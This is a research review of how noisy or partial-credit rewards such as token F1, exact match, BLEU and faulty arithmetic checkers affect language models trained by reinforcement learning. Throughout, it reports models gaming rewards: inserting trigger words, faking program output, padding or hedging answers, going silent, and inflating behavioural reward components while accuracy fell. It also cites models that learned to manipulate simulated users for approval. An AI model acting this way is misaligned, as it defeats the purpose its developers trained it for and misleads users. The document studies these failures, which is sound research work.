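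Improving the explained answers wouldn't solve the problem. Even if all of them were acceptable, their expected label would be only 0.50, below the 0.578 of short answers that are wrong 40% of the time. At their present quality, explained answers would have the higher expected label only if the proxy rejected fewer than about 18% of the acceptable ones.

This problem does not show up in the overall error rates. Across both styles, *b* is 0.29 and 1 − *a* − *b* is 0.69, a value at which constant error rates would do little harm. The proxy would even look better after training. Once the model gives only short answers, the rate of wrong rejections falls to 5%, because the model no longer gives the answers that the proxy misjudged.

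Imitation has the same bias. If half the model's answers are short, 62% of the accepted ones are short, and a model that reproduced the accepted data exactly would give short answers at that rate. If the acceptance rates stayed the same, the share would rise to 72% in the second round and 81% in the third. Nearly all the kept answers in both styles are acceptable, so a developer who checked the training data for mistakes would find very few.

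Wilson and colleagues' comparison of random and length-dependent errors supports the general point.

### Delay, plateau and collapse

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this distinction in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by adding errors to a perfect checker. Their labels are binary and enter training directly, but they come from a program that checks arithmetic, not from an overlap metric. They trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract decimal numbers over 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, using four responses to each of 64 new questions per step.

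Random errors flipped a fixed share of labels regardless of the response. Systematic errors depended on a feature of the response, such as a word, so the model could learn to produce or avoid that feature. The researchers distinguish three results: a delay, in which accuracy rises more slowly but ends near the level that correct labels produce; a plateau, in which it stops rising too early; and a collapse, in which it falls. The table shows final accuracy on 500 new questions, with 16 responses to each.

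| Error in the labels | Qwen | OLMo | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | – |
| Half of correct answers rejected at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Half of wrong answers accepted at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Correct answers rejected if they contain a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Wrong answers accepted if within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
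| Any answer accepted if it contains "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Any answer accepted if it contains "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

Before training, Qwen scored 20.6% and OLMo 16.2%. Random errors and systematic wrong rejections mostly delayed learning, but when half of OLMo's correct answers were rejected at random, it finished 13.5 points below the model trained with correct labels. Systematic wrong acceptances caused plateaus and collapses. A 32-billion-parameter OLMo model showed the same overall pattern.

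The rule that accepted near misses caused a plateau because, by about step 50, the checker was accepting almost every wrong answer the model gave. The answers within nearly every group then had identical labels, so the model learned nothing further from them. Token F1 also accepts some near misses, such as a date of birth that is one day off, so it could plausibly cause a similar plateau, though the experiment doesn't test this.

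The two trigger words had different effects because the models used them in different kinds of responses. The models earned the reward for "Certainly" by putting the word at the start of a normal solution, but they earned the reward for "python" by writing something that looked like a program and inventing its output. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the *conditional advantage*, which is the average advantage, under correct labels, of the responses that contain the trigger. A positive value means that these responses are better than average.

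They then trained OLMo separately on dozens of three-word triggers. "To the result" appeared in 12.1% of initial responses and had a conditional advantage of +0.27, and accuracy plateaued at 68% when training with it. "Reason step by" was about as common but had a conditional advantage of −0.13. The model learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering, and accuracy fell to 2%. "Let me verify" had a similar conditional advantage, −0.14, but appeared in only 5.9% of initial responses. The model never learned to use the phrase, and accuracy reached 89%. A harmful trigger therefore has to be common enough in the initial responses for training to reinforce it.

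It also has to work reliably. When "python" earned a good label only half the time, the models ignored it and learned almost normally.

The initial error rate predicted these outcomes poorly. In one test, the researchers accepted near misses only above the true value or only below it. This halved the range of accepted wrong answers, but training went worse than with the full range, probably because it trained the model to overestimate or underestimate.

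Wrong rejections seem to do little harm in these experiments, even in an extreme case. One checker rejected every correct answer written in English, so at first it rejected nearly everything. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then mastered the arithmetic. OLMo added repetitive English words that caused the language detector to make errors. Both cases were delays by the study's measure, which counted only the final number.

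A person who had asked in English might judge the Chinese answers differently. The models dropped the style that the checker rejected, as the two-style example predicts. Changing style doesn't make an arithmetic answer less correct, since the number is the same in Chinese. But when the rejected style is the better one, dropping it makes the answers worse, so the study offers little reassurance about a metric that rejects explanations.

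The model can't always avoid wrong labels by changing its style. Egashira and colleagues point out that if a checker rejects every answer in one subject, training on that subject can at best stall. Questions with incorrect or incomplete reference answers pose a similar problem. If the reference answer is "Moscow", no rewording of "Saint Petersburg" will match it.

### What other training studies found

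In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards and similarly concluded that the kind of error matters more than its rate. Most of the studies used binary labels from mathematics or code checkers.

Some models tolerate a lot of random label error. In one reviewed study, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on MATH-500 after training with the labels flipped for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% after training with correct labels and 4.8% before training. With 50% flipped, where 1 − *a* − *b* is zero, the model learned nothing, as the formula predicts.

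The formula doesn't predict the results for other models. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the labels were wrong, although 1 − *a* − *b* was still 0.4. In another study, flipping 10% of labels one response at a time lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points, whereas flipping up to 15% a whole group at a time lowered them by less than 2. In El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments, random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Gupta and Joshi attribute part of that drop to the training set-up, which had a fixed length, a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and no limit on the size of individual updates.

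Wrong acceptances also lowered scores more than wrong rejections did. When *Rate or Fate?* held 1 − *a* − *b* at 0.3, a model scored 14.6 if the label errors were mostly wrong acceptances and 16.0 if they were mostly wrong rejections, compared with 20.8 for a model trained on correct labels. The formula treats *a* and *b* alike, so it doesn't account for this difference.

Unlike simulated wrong rejections, real ones did lower final accuracy. A model trained with a rule-based mathematics checker scored 51.8 on average, and correcting the checker's wrong rejections raised the average to 54.5. The loss is modest, but it is more than a delay. Such a checker is also much more accurate than an overlap metric applied to free prose. In a study of LLM judges used for training, judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made the model worse, and those with 92% or more improved it. ROUGE-L agreed with the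 annotator on 69% of Llama's answers, even with a cut-off fitted to human labels. The tasks differ too much to compare these figures directly, but they are a reason not to rely on the more optimistic results.

A gain in accuracy doesn't prove that the labels were informative. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse with random rewards. Researchers still disagree about the cause. Training may have amplified a way of reasoning that Qwen already had, or the model may have seen the test questions before. Of the 46 reviewed studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, so tolerance for label errors could partly be a property of those models.

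### Whether KTO ignores mislabelled examples

KTO may give some protection against wrong labels. In the KTO paper, Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that the update from an example shrinks to zero as *r* becomes very large or very small. If a response labelled good has become extremely improbable during training, the label may well be a mistake, and KTO largely ignores the example. The method may also ignore examples that are correctly labelled but hard to learn, and they suggest a lower β and more passes through the data to reduce that risk.

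The loss formula determines how much protection this gives. An update's strength is proportional to σ(*u*)(1 − σ(*u*)), where *u* = β(*r* − *z*₀). It is greatest at *u* = 0 and falls to 42% of its maximum at *u* = ±2 and 7% at *u* = ±4. With β = 0.1, *u* = −4 means that *r* is 40 below the reference point. To reach that in a 100-token response, the average token would have to lose about a third of its probability.

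At the start of training, however, *r* and *z*₀ are zero for every example, so a wrongly rejected response affects the model as strongly as a rightly rejected one. KTO can discount the error only after other examples have moved the model in the opposite direction, which requires correct labels to outnumber wrong ones among similar responses. In the two-style example, 54% of the "bad" labels on explained answers are wrong, so the errors reinforce one another and KTO never discounts them.

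Another theorem in the paper covers labellers who disagree about which of two responses to a prompt is better. The best model under KTO with equal weights always produces the one the majority prefers, whereas Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses, can favour the minority's choice. This result has the same limit, because following the majority is an advantage only when the majority is right.

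Later theoretical work doesn't settle the question. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, say that no existing method fully cancels the influence of swapped preferences, even when the example is extreme. Their theorem covers DPO and four related methods, all of which learn from pairs, but not KTO. A badly wrong pair keeps a constant influence under DPO, while KTO's update for a badly wrong example shrinks to zero. In this respect KTO is closer to their proposed robust method than to DPO, but they don't test KTO.

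The practical evidence is less favourable. In the shape-selection game of Chen and colleagues, one KTO run got worse in the second and third rounds and began to produce impossible commands such as "Deselect select". The researchers suspect that repeated fine-tuning caused this, because each KTO round continued from the previous round's model while the other methods started afresh. Label errors may therefore not be the cause.

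*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) also ran KTO repeatedly, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate users for approval. KTO's tolerance for noise didn't prevent this because manipulative responses consistently earned good labels. The researchers blame the imperfect feedback rather than the method, and preliminary tests with a form of imitation gave similar results.

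## What models learn when overlap is the reward

A deliberately faulty arithmetic checker shows what label errors can do in principle. Overlap metrics also make errors, and several studies from 2026 trained the same model with different rewards to compare the effects. Most of the models are search agents, which write queries, read the passages a search engine returns, and put a short answer between two markers. A program scores only the text between the markers, so the searches and the reasoning receive no direct reward.

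Exact match is the only binary overlap label in these studies. Token F1 always enters as a graded reward, without a cut-off.

### Exact match against token F1

In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen2.5 models, with seven and three billion parameters, on questions from NQ and HotpotQA. They used PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm in which a second network estimates the expected reward. The table gives the larger model's averages over seven question-answering benchmarks.

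| Reward in training | Kind | Exact match | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token F1 | Graded | 39.1% | 0.471 |
| Exact match | Binary | 42.2% | 0.496 |
| Token F1 with two penalties | Graded | 42.9% | 0.525 |

Exact-match training scored higher even on F1, the metric that F1 training was supposed to raise. But F1 training did better on one of the seven benchmarks, 2WikiMultiHopQA, and with the smaller model the two rewards produced similar exact-match scores, 28.8% and 29.7%.

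The third reward subtracts 0.1 from F1 if the agent never searches and another 0.1 if it never answers. It did slightly better than exact match, but no exact-match run in the comparison used the same penalties, so the result doesn't show that F1 is the better metric once an agent reliably answers.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) found the opposite order with a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. They trained it with GRPO on MuSiQue, whose questions each require two to four linked facts, and did three runs with each reward. One reward was F1 with a floor, which gives 0.1 to a correctly formatted answer that shares no word with the reference. The last column covers the four benchmarks whose questions require combining several facts.

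| Reward in training | Kind | Exact match | Attempts that ended without an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Binary | 27.1% | 22.8% |
| Token F1 | Graded | 30.5% | 12.7% |
| Token F1 with a floor | Graded | 30.7% | 5.0% |

The untrained model scored 9.2%. Exact match came last in all three runs, which would have a 1 in 27 chance of happening if the rewards were equally good. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because the comparison stops at 180 steps, little more than half of one pass through the training questions, and the researchers picked each run's best checkpoint using the same questions on which they report its score. Exact match may just be slower, since the one exact-match run that continued past 300 steps rose from 24.9% to 31.8%, overtaking the F1 run with a floor.

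Jayadas and colleagues suspect that exact matches were too rare to learn from. GRPO gets no training signal from a group of responses that all receive the same reward. Early in training, about 4.5% of responses matched exactly, and each group had five responses. If every question were equally hard, all five would fail in 0.955⁵, or 79%, of groups. F1 can still rank the responses in such a group by their partial overlap. Exact-match training produced the weakest updates in every run, which supports this explanation, but the researchers present it as a hypothesis because they did not record how much the rewards varied within groups.

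Larger models can run into the same problem. In *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) first used exact match as the reward for a seven-billion-parameter model that answers questions about long earlier conversations. They could fit only four responses per question on their single graphics processor, and almost no group of four contained a match, so they switched to F1.

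R1-Searcher, an earlier search agent with seven billion parameters, also did better when rewarded for F1 than for exact match, in a single-run comparison that Jayadas and colleagues cite. Two comparisons of search agents are therefore in favour of F1 and one is against, and model size doesn't explain the difference.

The wording of the prompt also affects the scores. Xu and colleagues gained 1.9 points by removing an instruction to reason before every search, compared with a 3.1-point difference between their two rewards. Jayadas and colleagues shortened the untrained model's prompt and raised its score to 6.6 times the original.

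### Why partial credit lengthens answers

Over the first 250 steps, while training was still stable, answers under the F1 reward in the study by Xu and colleagues were 18% longer on average than answers under exact match. The F1 formula gives a reason to expect this. Suppose a response has *n* words, of which *s* are expected to match a reference answer of *m* words. Its expected F1 is 2*s*/(*m* + *n*). Adding a word that has a probability *q* of matching a further reference word changes the expected score to

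2(*s* + *q*)/(*m* + *n* + 1),

which is higher whenever *q* is greater than *s*/(*m* + *n*). That threshold is half of the expected F1 before the addition. On a question where the model can expect a score of 0.5, it pays to add any word with more than a 25% chance of matching, even though the word is probably wrong.

Using F1 as the reward encourages hedging. If a model gives "Paris" a 60% chance of being the stored answer and "Lyon" 40%, answering "Paris" has an expected score of 0.6 under both F1 and exact match. Answering "Paris Lyon" guarantees an F1 of 2/3, because one of the two words must match, but it scores 0 on exact match. Naming both cities has the higher expected F1 unless the model gives one of them at least a two-thirds chance.

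A cut-off strengthens the incentive. With an F1 cut-off of 0.5, "Paris Lyon" always gets the label "good", whereas "Paris" gets it 60% of the time. If the rule is "at least 0.5", a model could even list three cities and pass, because an answer that contains the whole reference can be up to three times as long as the reference.

Nobody in these studies counted hedged answers, so the longer answers may contain harmless additions, such as a first name or a unit, rather than hedges. Jayadas and colleagues measured both how often a response exactly matched the reference answer and how often it contained that answer. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the share of responses containing the reference answer that contained nothing else. This share shows how closely models trained with each reward keep to the reference wording.

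| Model | Response contains the reference | Response equals the reference | Share with nothing added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 14.6% | 9.2% | 63% |
| Exact-match reward | 30.0% | 27.1% | 90% |
| F1 reward | 37.0% | 30.5% | 82% |
| F1 reward with a floor | 35.3% | 30.7% | 87% |

All three rewards taught the model to give only the answer, and the exact-match reward did so most thoroughly. Part of every gain in exact-match score therefore came from leaving out extra text. The untrained model would have scored 14.6% instead of 9.2% if it had added nothing to the answers it already found. Most of the improvement still came from finding more answers. The F1 reward led the exact-match reward by 7.0 points in answers found, twice its lead in exact-match score. Some of that larger lead may be due to length, since a longer response has more chances to contain the reference.

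### Silence

Xu and colleagues' training runs with F1 as the reward eventually collapsed. Each sharp fall in the overall score came with a fall in the share of questions the agent answered, while its accuracy on the questions it did answer hardly changed. For example, an agent that answers only 60% of the questions and gets 45% of those right is right on 27% overall. The researchers call this failure to answer "answer avoidance", and both model sizes developed it.

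They attribute the collapse to missing and wrong answers both earning 0, so that nothing discourages the agent from giving up. This explains the lack of pressure against silence but not the collapse, because an attempt always has some chance of a positive reward, so silence never has the higher expected reward. Exact match also gives 0 to both, and it rewards fewer attempts than F1 does. By this argument, the exact-match runs should have collapsed first, but they stayed stable.

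In the smaller model of Jayadas and colleagues, by contrast, attempts ended without an answer almost twice as often after training on exact match as after training on F1, and the plain F1 runs never collapsed. The missing answers came from a token limit. An agent had 8,192 tokens for each question, and a response that used them all scored 0 because it never reached its answer. By the end of training, F1 models hit this limit on about 1% of attempts, but exact-match models still hit it on 10% to 36%. When the exact-match model did finish, it was about as accurate as the others. With two searches, the number at which every model did best, it was right on 38.6% of its completed attempts, compared with 37.8% for the F1 model. This comparison is rough, because completed attempts may cover easier questions for one model than for another.

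Three of these projects added a small reward for answering, with different results. Xu and colleagues' penalty and Jayadas and colleagues' floor both scored a wrong answer 0.1 higher than no answer. The penalty, together with the one for not searching, raised exact match by 3.8 points in a run that otherwise collapsed. The floor more than halved the number of missing answers but raised exact match by only 0.2 points. Wan and colleagues tested a small bonus for any answer on an agent whose main reward came from an LLM judge, and found almost no effect. Rewarding answers apparently helps when an agent has stopped giving them, and does little otherwise.

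A model can fall into the useless habit of saying nothing or of giving every question the same reply, as one model learned to do under majority voting. Scoring against a stored reference answer prevents the second habit, because a fixed reply can match only the questions that happen to share its answer.

### Near misses, and a judge in place of F1

Wan and colleagues made a bigger change to the reward. Their agent, built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, searches and reads the live web. They first trained it with F1 as a graded reward, then replaced F1 with a reward based on whether a cheap language model judged the answer correct. They kept everything else the same and ran each version three times.

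The judge-trained agent did substantially better than the F1-trained one, but the paper shows this gain only in learning curves and gives no number for it. The F1-trained agent answered 61.4% of the test questions correctly. Switching to a judge, changing the reinforcement learning algorithm and improving the selection of training questions together raised this to 69.9%. The other two changes also helped, so the judge accounts for only part of the 8.5-point gain. The paper's headline result of 71.1% includes one more change, which lets the agent recover from its errors at test time.

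A language model also graded the test, and it came from the same family as the training judge. If the grader and the judge share mistakes, the grading favours the judge-trained agent. Two checks reduce this concern. The researchers inspected 100 of the grader's verdicts by hand and found strong agreement, and a training judge from a different company worked equally well.

The judge's scores are binary, while F1 gives partial credit, so this comparison is evidence against the idea that a reward needs partial credit. Which answers get credit seems to matter more. The examples below are cases where F1 and the judge disagreed.

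| Question about | Reference answer | Response | Correct? | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A director's birthday | June 16, 1911 | June 16, 1909 | No | 0.67 |
| An illustrator of an Oz book | Lauren McGraw Wagner | Laurel McGraw Wagner | No | 0.67 |
| A polynomial | 1 + 3x + 6x² + 8x³ + … | 1 + x + x² + x³ + … | No | 0.82 |
| Why the Soviets won no medals in 1984 | their nations boycotted games | Boycott | Yes | 0 |
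| Who decides in an autocracy | one person | Autocrat | Yes | 0 |
| Whose side Ares took | the Trojan side | Trojans | Yes | 0 |

The wrong answers copy the form of the reference and err in one detail. The right answers choose their own words.

GRPO makes every response with an above-average reward more probable, so partial credit for a near miss can reinforce the wrong answer itself rather than only guide the model toward the right one. Suppose one of eight responses gives the director's birthday correctly, three give the wrong year, and four share no word with the reference. The table shows their advantages.

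| Response | Number | F1 reward | Exact match or an accurate judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 16, 1911 | 1 | +1.61 | +2.65 |
| June 16, 1909 | 3 | +0.75 each | −0.38 each |
| No shared word | 4 | −0.97 each | −0.38 each |

With F1 as the reward, the three wrong dates together get a larger push (2.25) than the single right one. Exact match and a judge would both discourage the wrong year, but only the judge would reward an answer like "Trojans".

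If the model never answers a question correctly, training on F1 can only teach it which wrong answers to prefer. This resembles the arithmetic experiment in which a checker accepted answers within 10% of the true value and training stalled. However, F1 still scores the right answer higher than a near miss, whereas that checker accepted both.

### Reward that rises while accuracy falls

The clearest report of a reward and accuracy parting company involves F1 as one component of five. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a four-billion-parameter search agent whose graded reward added up

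- the F1 of the final answer;
- a bonus for using words from the retrieved passages;
- penalties for the number of searches, for repeated queries and for malformed commands.

At step 500, the agent's exact match on separate test questions averaged about 26.8%. By step 1,000, the training reward had risen to about 0.50, but exact match had fallen to about 19.9%. At that point, the agent was making roughly one search per question, and about 88% of its answers counted as grounded in the passages. It had learned to look well behaved, which earned reward even when the answer was wrong. Training broke down around step 1,302, as responses grew until they hit the length limit. Doubling the limit only postponed the breakdown to step 1,416.

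The agent raised its reward through the four parts other than F1, so the fall can't be attributed to F1. The size of the fall is also uncertain. Two evaluations of a later version of the agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%. That difference is larger than the reported fall, and Verma does not resolve it.

Verma's remedy multiplies the four behavioural parts of the reward by F1 × σ(F1), where σ is the logistic function, so they add nothing when F1 is 0. Verma reports that the exploitation stopped. However, the multiplier has the same weakness as F1. For the wrong birthday, with an F1 of 0.67, it is 0.44, or 60% of its value for a perfect answer, while for "Autocrat" it is 0.

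Training on F1 alone went even worse in this project. Verma stopped the run at about step 600, after the agent began issuing many redundant queries and training collapsed. Verma's explanation is that a single reward stops being useful once the model has learned what it can from it, whereas several different rewards rarely stop being useful at the same time. The run also had no penalty for searching, and F1 doesn't depend on the number of searches.

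Under the same reward, the agents trained by Jayadas and colleagues changed in the opposite direction. In the longest run, F1 training cut searches from 6.6 to 3.4 per question. The token limit probably explains the difference, because it penalized long attempts by cutting them off before they gave an answer. Both results are consistent with a reward that doesn't depend on how the agent works, which leaves other features of the set-up to determine its behavior.

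Jayadas and colleagues also warn about comparing training curves. In the same set of runs, F1 with a floor reached the highest reward of the three (0.358) but the lowest peak rate of exact matches during training (20.5%). Exact-match training reached a reward of 0.216 with a slightly higher rate, 21.6%. Unlike in Verma's result, no model got worse over time. The reward for F1 with a floor was higher because the floor gives credit for wrong answers. The three rewards already differed by a factor of 2.5 at the start, when the models were equally accurate.

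### F1 as a measure of what training achieved

A developer who trains with a reward other than an overlap metric may still use F1 to check the outcome. Gan, Lee and Kang (2026) provide a test of this check in *SanSi*, where the reward is a classifier score. The classifier, also called SanSi, processes its input once or several times, then assigns a probability to each of several listed options. The researchers had a 1.7-billion-parameter model propose several answers to a question, gave SanSi the distinct ones as options, and used each answer's probability as its graded reward. Training never used the reference answers.

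They compared four versions of this reward, taken after one, two, four and eight passes, with three runs each. A language model then graded the answers to 3,000 test questions.

| Reward | Graded correct | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.0% | 0.395 |
| SanSi after one pass | 37.5% | 0.291 |
| SanSi after eight passes | 52.1% | 0.473 |

Two passes gave 46.0% correct and four gave 51.1%. Gan and colleagues attribute the differences to the quality of the reward. They measured how often, early in training, the reward ranked an answer that matched the reference above one that didn't. The one-pass reward did so 78% of the time, and the eight-pass reward 90%.

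The one-pass reward did not change accuracy but made the answers twice as long, and F1 fell by more than ten points out of 100. Doubling the length of a perfect answer lowers its F1 from 100 to about 67, so padding alone could account for a fall of this size. A developer relying on F1 would have concluded that training had damaged the model. With the eight-pass reward, the share of correct answers rose by 15 points and F1 by about 8, roughly half as much. F1 still ranked the eight-pass reward above the one-pass reward, as the grader did.

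The memory-agent study offers some evidence that F1 is adequate for ranking models. He, Lin and colleagues trained three versions of their model on different sets of questions, using the same graded reward, F1 plus up to 0.2 for correct formatting. They had a language model rate answers from these three and the untrained model on a scale of 1 to 5. They report that the models' order by these ratings did not differ systematically from their order by F1, and they kept F1 as their main measure.

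This is weak support. No version had a different kind of reward, so the study can't show how F1 training compares with an alternative. The four models also scored almost the same, with average ratings of 3.22 to 3.39 and F1 scores of 0.119 to 0.131 on one benchmark and 0.141 to 0.155 on the other. The F1 order on the first benchmark is in doubt. In the paper's summary, the model trained on mixed data ranks first at 0.131 and the one trained on a single dataset ranks second at 0.123, but averaging the paper's own scores by question type gives 0.120 and 0.131, respectively.

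### What each behaviour earns

These studies point to five behaviours that overlap rewards encourage or fail to discourage: brevity, copying the form of the reference, hedging, near misses and not answering. The evidence for them is uneven. Trained models did give barer answers, and some stopped answering. Researchers have shown that F1 gives credit to individual answers that are near misses, but they haven't measured how much more often a model produces them after training. Hedging is a prediction from the formula.

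The director's birthday shows what each behaviour earns. The reference answer is "June 16, 1911", and the scores use the *SQuAD* clean-up.

| Behaviour | Response | Acceptable? | Exact match | Token F1 | Label at an F1 cut-off of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief, same form | June 16, 1911 | Yes | 1 | 1 | Good |
| Brief, different order | 16 June 1911 | Yes | 0 | 1 | Good |
| Brief, different form | 16/6/1911 | Yes | 0 | 0 | Bad |
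| Full sentence | According to his official biography, the director was born on June 16, 1911. | Yes | 0 | 0.40 | Bad |
| Hedge | June 16, 1911 or 1909 | Usually not | 0 | 0.75 | Good |
| Near miss | June 16, 1909 | No | 0 | 0.67 | Good |
| Silence | (none) | No | 0 | 0 | Bad |

Exact match wrongly labels three of the four acceptable responses bad, but it labels no false response good. F1 with a cut-off labels one of those three good, but it also labels the hedge and the wrong year good. A model trained on the F1 labels would be rewarded for guessing a year, but not for writing the correct date in figures or in a full sentence.

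## Trained models and simulated feedback compared with human judgment

Training on an overlap metric usually raises that metric, so a higher score is weak evidence that the responses have improved. Human ratings of the trained model's output are a better test. Most of the studies below used the metric as a graded reward, and only a few used binary labels.

### Early results in translation and summarisation

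In an early large test, Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016, *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*) trained an English-to-French system on human translations, then continued training with a sentence-level variant of BLEU as the reward. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017, *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*) used ROUGE-L as the reward to train a model to summarize news. Both teams asked people to rate the output.

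| System | Training | Metric | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Imitation only | BLEU 40.35 | 4.46 out of 6 |
| Translation | Imitation, then metric reward | BLEU 41.16 | 4.44 out of 6 |
| Summaries | Imitation only | ROUGE-L 35.49 | Readability 6.76 out of 10 |
| Summaries | Metric reward only | ROUGE-L 39.08 | Readability 4.18 out of 10 |
| Summaries | Both at once | ROUGE-L 36.90 | Readability 7.04 out of 10 |

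In translation, BLEU rose by 0.8 points but human ratings did not change. In summarisation, the model with the highest ROUGE-L produced the least readable summaries, which tended to end mid-sentence. Adding imitation of human summaries to the reward gave the best ratings but lowered ROUGE-L somewhat.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used ROUGE to select summaries instead of to train a model, sampling many summaries of a text and keeping the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates grew, the quality of the chosen summary, as judged by people, peaked sooner and at a lower level than when a reward model chose. ROUGE matched human labellers' choices in about 57% of pairs of summaries from a model trained by imitation. For the better summaries from a model trained on human feedback, it matched their choices in only about 50%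 of pairs, which is no better than chance.

### Simulated raters

Simulated ratings let researchers test whether a model can learn from ratings before paying people to provide them. Nguyen and colleagues trained German-to-English and Chinese-to-English systems on BLEU scores distorted to imitate coarse, noisy and harsh raters. The gains below are in average sentence-level BLEU (0 to 100) after one pass through the training sentences.

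| Simulated rater | What the model received | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | The BLEU score itself | Gains of 2.82 (German) and 1.08 (Chinese) |
| Coarse | Scores rounded to six or more levels | No loss of gain |
| Very coarse | Scores rounded to 0 or 1 | Smaller gains, but still at least a point |
| Noisy | Scores that varied as much as real ratings do | Gains about 30% smaller |
| Very harsh | Scores raised to the fourth power | Gains up to 35% smaller |
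| Generous | Scores raised to a power below 1 | Gains at most 7% smaller |

The "very coarse" row is a direct test of binary training labels made from an overlap metric, with a cut-off at 0.5. The researchers measured success in BLEU and nobody read the translations, so the result shows only that binary labels made from BLEU can raise BLEU.

The simulated noise was also of a mild kind. The researchers scattered the simulated ratings evenly around the true BLEU score, so the errors largely cancel out over many sentences, as randomly flipped labels do. They based the size of the errors on 7,200 sentences that several people had rated, where one person could easily give anything from 20 to 80 to a translation that averaged 50 out of 100.

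### Ratings from real shoppers

*Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* shows how much real users' ratings can differ from annotators' judgments. Visitors to eBay's Spanish site rated machine-translated product titles from one to five stars, giving about 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles. Three bilingual annotators then rated 1,000 of the titles again, and their average ratings had no correlation with the shoppers' (−0.05). Shoppers gave one title for bean seeds one star, while the annotators gave it an average of 4.66.

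Shoppers had no instructions, and some may have been rating the product, the picture or the sale rather than the translation. The annotators' ratings are also a weak standard, because even with instructions the annotators barely agreed with one another (a chance-corrected agreement of 0.12). It is hard to rate the translation quality of a string of keywords such as "Universal 4in1 Dual USB Car Charger".

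The researchers trained a translation system on the star ratings and, separately, on simulated ratings computed with BLEU. They used two learning methods. The first learns only from scored translations, and the second also trains a small model to predict scores for other translations.

| Feedback | BLEU, first method | BLEU, second method |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting system) | 28.4 | 28.4 |
| Star ratings | 28.2 | 28.4 |
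| Star ratings, shuffled among titles | 28.2 | – |
| Simulated ratings | 30.2 | 31.1 |
| Simulated ratings, shuffled among titles | 28.2 | – |

The methods gained no more from real ratings than from shuffled ones, but they gained 1.8 and 2.7 points from simulated ratings. A developer who had tested them only in simulation would have wrongly expected a gain from real users' ratings.

The test measured quality with BLEU, which favours a system trained on BLEU, so the result doesn't show that BLEU gives better training feedback than people do. Simulated ratings are also easy to learn because the same translation always gets the same score. A model trained to predict them reached a correlation of 0.88 with the true values, compared with 0.12 for star ratings.

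The study also tested a cut-off by training the system only on the translations of titles with five stars, which raised BLEU to 34.4. A random selection of the same size raised it to 34.2, and using every title raised it to 34.5. The differences among the three were not statistically significant. The system improved because it was trained on product titles, which its original training data lacked, and selecting by stars added nothing. Without the random selection for comparison, the improvement could have been mistaken for an effect of the filter.

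Word matching did help when the researchers rewarded the system for using a shopper's own search words in the translated title. They applied this reward when a shopper searched in Spanish and clicked on a result. A shopper who types "candado" for a bicycle lock should see "candado" in the title, not the synonym "cerradura". The study's measure of how well titles reused search words rose from 46.0 to 68.1 with the reward, compared with 63.2 after training on the same titles without it. BLEU was also slightly higher. The researchers had to combine the reward with ordinary imitation training, because the reward alone would have taught the system to write only search words. Matching these words was useful in itself because they came from the person who would read the title.

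### One system with both kinds of feedback

*Improving a Neural Semantic Parser by Counterfactual Learning from Human Bandit Feedback* used human and simulated feedback on the same system, which turns questions about a map into database queries. Nine people judged the queries for about 1,000 questions. They saw each query as a list of plain statements about details such as which town it searched and what it searched for, and marked each statement right or wrong. They took 16 seconds per query on average. For the simulated feedback, a program compared each query with a stored one.

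| | People | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Queries with feedback | 995 | 22,765 |
| Share judged entirely right | 53% | 46% |
| Gain from imitating the queries judged entirely right | 0.3 points | 5.8 points |
| Largest gain, from also crediting the correct parts of other queries | 1.0 point | 7.0 points |

The gains are in a score for correct answers, which started at 57.5 out of 100. (This is the paper's F1 score, which doesn't measure word overlap.) The gain was far larger with simulated feedback, but the program judged 23 times as many queries as the people did, so the study doesn't show which kind of feedback improves the model more per query.

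The third row of results is further evidence on binary training labels. The system imitated only the queries that exactly matched the stored ones, and its answers improved. The test ran the new queries on the database and checked the answers, which made it more independent than a BLEU test. Exact matching suits database queries because there are far fewer ways to write a correct query than a correct paragraph.

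People passed a larger share of the queries than the program did. If the first 1,000 questions are typical of the rest, this is likely because exact matching rejected queries that would have worked, or because people missed some errors.

### Binary labels in question answering

Gao and colleagues provide the most extensive test of simulated binary labels. Their program accepts an answer only if its position in the passage exactly matches that of the stored answer. They first trained the model on a small number of stored answers, then continued with labels alone. In one version, the model learned from each label as soon as it received it. In the other, it answered all the questions first, then trained repeatedly on that one set of labels. The table shows token F1 on test questions for models that started with 1,024 stored answers.

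| Dataset | Before | Fresh labels | One fixed set of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 78.0 | 85.2 | 86.5 |
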